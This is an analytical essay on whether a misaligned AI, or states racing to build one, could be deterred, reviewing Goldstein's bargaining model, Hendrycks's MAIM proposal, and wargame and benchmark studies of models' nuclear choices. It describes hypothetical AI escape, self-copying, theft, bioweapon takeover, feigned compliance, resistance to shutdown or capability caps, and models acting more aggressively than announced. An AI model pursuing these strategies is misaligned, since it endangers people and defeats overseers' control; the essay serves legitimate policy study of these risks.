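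Cold War planners never had to deter a machine. The worst one they imagined was a doomsday device that went off by accident, and an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that even that device had no will of its own. Nuclear security requires controlling people, but AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found the comparison useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies will not work for AI.

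In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain because fighting people would do them almost no harm. Deterrence therefore applies only to a middle range of power, and if AI improves quickly, it may not stay in that range for long.

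### What a misaligned AI could lose

An AI needs chips to run on. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and most of them sit in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily detect an undeclared data centre. A government could threaten to cut the power or bomb the building, and the AI could not move it. Data centres are therefore the closest equivalent a misaligned AI has to the cities that Cold War powers threatened to destroy.

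Threatening to destroy the data centres an AI system runs on is a weak deterrent for two reasons. People use the same data centres, and the more they depend on AI, the more they would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. Some data centres are also in cities, so an attack could kill many people who live nearby.

The AI may also have copies elsewhere. A trained model is a set of files, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an escaped system might spread copies across scattered data centres and steal money to pay for them. If it cares only that one copy survives, a government has to destroy them all:

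| Sites holding a copy | Chance of destroying every copy, if each attempt works 90% of the time | If each attempt works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | Practically zero | 13% |

The calculation assumes that the government knows about every site. But a stored copy can do nothing without chips, so the threat to hardware still has some deterrent effect on an AI that wants to act in the world rather than just exist.

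A government could also threaten the AI's goals, as the American and Philippine governments threatened the cause of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, but it would first have to know what those goals were. An AI acquires its goals in training, and they may differ from what its developers intended. If they were exactly opposed to human goals, bargaining with the AI would be impossible, as it is with the most extreme terrorist groups.

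An AI would probably want to keep running, whatever its goals, because it could then do more to achieve them. But since survival would only be a means to those goals, it might accept being shut down if a copy or successor would keep pursuing them. The threat of shutdown would also mean little to an AI that expected its developers to retrain or replace it soon anyway. Like a ruler facing certain defeat, such an AI would have little left to lose from retaliation.

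### Whether people could still retaliate

A misaligned AI could attack the people who would have to respond, whereas a Soviet first strike would have targeted American weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI hacks household and factory robots, uses them to release several biological weapons, and rebuilds what it needs after human resistance has collapsed. If the AI expected this to work, it would estimate that s, the probability in the deterrence formula that retaliation survives and gets through, was close to zero.

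Some human forces would be hard for an AI system to disable. Governments can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks. They could also damage data centres over a huge area by detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, because the electromagnetic pulse can burn out power grids and electronics. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses this as a way China might stop an American AI project. A government could also use such a pulse to stop an AI, but doing so would cut power to its own hospitals and water supply, so the AI might doubt that anyone would give the order.

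A misaligned AI might never make a first move that others could identify and punish. Instead, companies and armies may hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors have done so, until they can no longer operate without it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a loss of control through many small and apparently sensible choices.

### Tracing its acts and trusting its promises

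An AI running on its developer's own computers would leave records there, giving investigators more evidence than they have after a disease outbreak that looks natural. An escaped AI could use stolen accounts or pay people who did not know whom they were working for. Investigators might then blame a foreign government, so a misaligned AI could start a war between two nuclear states, as Cold War planners feared a third country might. If one of several identical copies of an AI attacks, it is also unclear whether punishing the others would be just, or whether they would regard it as punishment.

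Neither side could easily reassure the other. An AI may say that it accepts human control and behave well, but this is weak evidence, because an AI waiting for a better moment to resist would do the same. Researchers might one day be able to check an AI's intentions by examining its inner workings, which was impossible with Cold War leaders, but they still understand those workings poorly.

The AI would also have trouble trusting people. Developers often test models in invented situations, so an AI that received an offer could reasonably suspect that it was a test. Even if the offer were real, no court would make the government keep its word, and a later government might break it.

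### Why an AI might hold back

For now, any AI needs people to staff power stations, repair cooling systems and run the factories that make chips. An AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity, so people and AI are hostages to each other in something like Schelling's sense. This restraint is more dependable than most of the others because it doesn't require anyone to threaten retaliation or identify the culprit. It will weaken as robots take over the work. A patient AI would wait for that, and people who expected this would have a reason to act first.

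An AI might also accept a bargain. Goldstein uses a standard model in which two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. A war destroys a share d of them, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it expects p × (1 − d) from a war and humanity expects (1 − p) × (1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each expects 0.4. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting, and such divisions exist because a deal preserves the resources that war would destroy.

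### How bargaining could fail

In this model war needs a special explanation, and Goldstein thinks people and AI would be unusually exposed to three.

Humans and an AI may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute, and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each then expects fighting to yield 56 percent of the original resources. Together they expect 112 percent, so no division can satisfy both. At this level of destruction, bargaining fails whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. Generals can judge a human enemy's strength by studying its past wars and counting its tanks. An AI's strength is harder to judge because nobody has fought one, and multiple-choice test scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in a war. Some weapons also affect only one side, such as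 germs that kill people but don't damage computer hardware. Many people also assume that AI will always be docile, and someone who is certain of winning will see no need to bargain.

The balance of power may also shift. An AI that keeps improving will be stronger next year, and it cannot credibly promise not to use that strength to demand better terms. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of winning a war now and a 10 percent chance later. There are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and a war now destroys 20 percent of the resources in both and leaves the rest to the winner. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to humanity. If the AI instead gives humanity everything in the first period and only what humanity could expect from fighting in the second, peace is worth 1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 1.08. Humanity does better to attack, and an AI that understands this has a reason to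 strike first.

Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability the most dangerous, because rational rivals can sometimes adjust a bargain to gradual change. Some of the most obvious bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to let people install an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people who agreed to let the AI improve itself.

Wars between people and AI might also be hard to limit, because the two sides would lack focal points like the borders and coastlines that limited the Korean War. An AI may have no civilians to spare in return for sparing ours, and no territory or cities. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs, the AI's first:

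| | Humanity fights a total war | Humanity fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same, and without a recognisable limit it has little reason to think so.

This part of the argument may be too pessimistic while AI depends on large data centres. These are visible and have clear physical boundaries, and both sides could understand a limit such as "no attacks on data centres, no attacks on power stations that serve cities". The limit would be less useful to an AI that could run anywhere.

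### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests better tests of what AI can do in a conflict, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. To prevent power shifts, governments could cap the growth of AI abilities and forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate.

He also proposes giving AI systems things to lose. They could have property and the right to make contracts, which would let them trade with people. They could also have citizenship in democracies, or even their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Governments could publish "price lists" that match each human city with the cluster of computers an AI would lose if it destroyed that city. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such lists for nuclear war in 1955.

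A price list could work only if the AI valued that cluster and had not copied itself elsewhere. The larger gifts of land, money and votes would give an AI more to lose from a war, but by Goldstein's own argument about power, they would also leave it better placed to win one. Capping its abilities first would make such gifts safer, but an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably resist the cap.

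### Models that play national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

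Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's rule for random accidents turned a smaller attack by GPT-5.2 into a full one.

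The rules explain part of this. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. Payne also assigned each model a leader to play. One, who resembles Khrushchev, was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic" and had a high tolerance for risk. Models playing the same leader still behaved differently, so some of their habits were their own. GPT-5.2, for example, was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them except the one against itself, but it won three-quarters of the games with a deadline.

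The model showed these habits while playing a head of state. Someone else had chosen its aims, and it lost nothing when its imaginary cities were destroyed. A misaligned AI would have its own aims, which might not include territory, and it could lose its hardware or its copies. The games are therefore useful to a government considering asking such models for advice, but they provide very little evidence of what an AI would do in pursuit of its own aims.

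An AI's honesty when the stakes are low may be a poor guide to how honest it will be when they are high. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. When they rose to the middle of the range, where nuclear use began, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found much less willingness to use nuclear weapons. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended using them in under 2 percent.

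GPT-5.2 was in both studies. In Payne's study, it used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would have led to nuclear use in only about 28 percent of games. The repeated contest, the deadlines and the scoring probably account for much of the difference, though nobody has tested them separately.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in national policy. They also had no human answers for comparison, so the study cannot show whether experts would have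 been more consistent. But a rival that might respond differently to the same threat each time is hard to deter reliably.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a misaligned AI is so hard to deter, governments might instead deter the people who would build it. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The threat targets governments, which have territory, power stations, and voters or party officials to worry about.

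They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. The recursion might produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals would be in danger whether the state that built it kept control of it or lost control.

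The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spying on the project. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil its training data, and after that openly attack its cooling or power supply. Later steps would be missile strikes on data centres and, last, threats to other things that the state running the project values. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept cities exposed. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

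MAIM can work only before a dangerous AI is loose. It would do nothing to deter the AI itself.

### Seeing the danger and knowing where the line is

In 1949 American and British aircraft caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute article, nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals. Development is spread across many laboratories, and spies watching a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

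False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 100 is a bid for dominance, and analysts correctly identify 90 percent of these but also suspect 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 15 percent of the projects they suspect would be real bids. The rest would be harmless projects, such as a new national computing service, and sabotaging one could start a needless conflict.

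*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that fully automated research is too late a red line for states to act on, because it may leave them little time to respond. The line is also unclear, since AI does a little more of the research with each new model and no single step looks worth a war. States could demand inspections, but they would need a credible threat to obtain them, and without inspections they would not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI, which favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier, would draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can see more easily.

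Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can deter without a precise line. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The cyberattack example is reasonable, but research that becomes slightly more automated every month produces no event as easy to recognise as an attack that blacks out a country.

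### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a saved version of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 10,000, a project costs 300, and sabotage stops it nine times in ten. The remaining one-in-ten chance is worth 1,000, so the government should go ahead. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten other things it values, adding an expected loss of more than 700, and such threats make a wider war more likely.

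Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined state and made it spend money on protection. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, arguing that MAIM stops a project in advance and so works whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. They are right about stopping the project, but a victim that guesses wrong may retaliate against the wrong country, and sabotage is a poor warning if nobody knows who did it.

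They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China have them.

### The pressure to go first

Fear of sabotage could also cause the attacks it was supposed to prevent. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which each side expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it should attack first. Schelling described this reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1958, and here neither side has an equivalent of submarines at sea that would let it wait. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right about the source, but preparing sabotage in advance could still make the danger worse.

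Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared catastrophe would not be enough to stop the race. Suppose winning is worth 100, and whoever wins, there is a 30 percent chance of an AI disaster that does 1,000 worth of damage to each side. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 300, or −230, and the loser −300, so racing is better by 70. If the damage were 10,000, both figures would be far worse, but racing would still be better by 70, because the expected damage is the same whether a side wins or loses.

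The result depends on Tan's assumption that one side cannot reduce the danger by waiting. If waiting lowered the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 percent, it would be worth −200 in the first example and would be the better choice. But where the assumption holds, only a cost that falls on the racer alone can deter it. Tan proposes legal liability, along with sharing the prize so that losing matters less. Sabotage also imposes a cost on the racer alone, which is an argument for MAIM that its critics have not answered.

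Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that MAIM depends on several uncertain steps. Delaney also points out that MAIM requires AI companies to have less than the strongest possible security, because rivals need to be able to see what is happening and interfere. Weaker security would also make it easier for a small group to steal a dangerous model.
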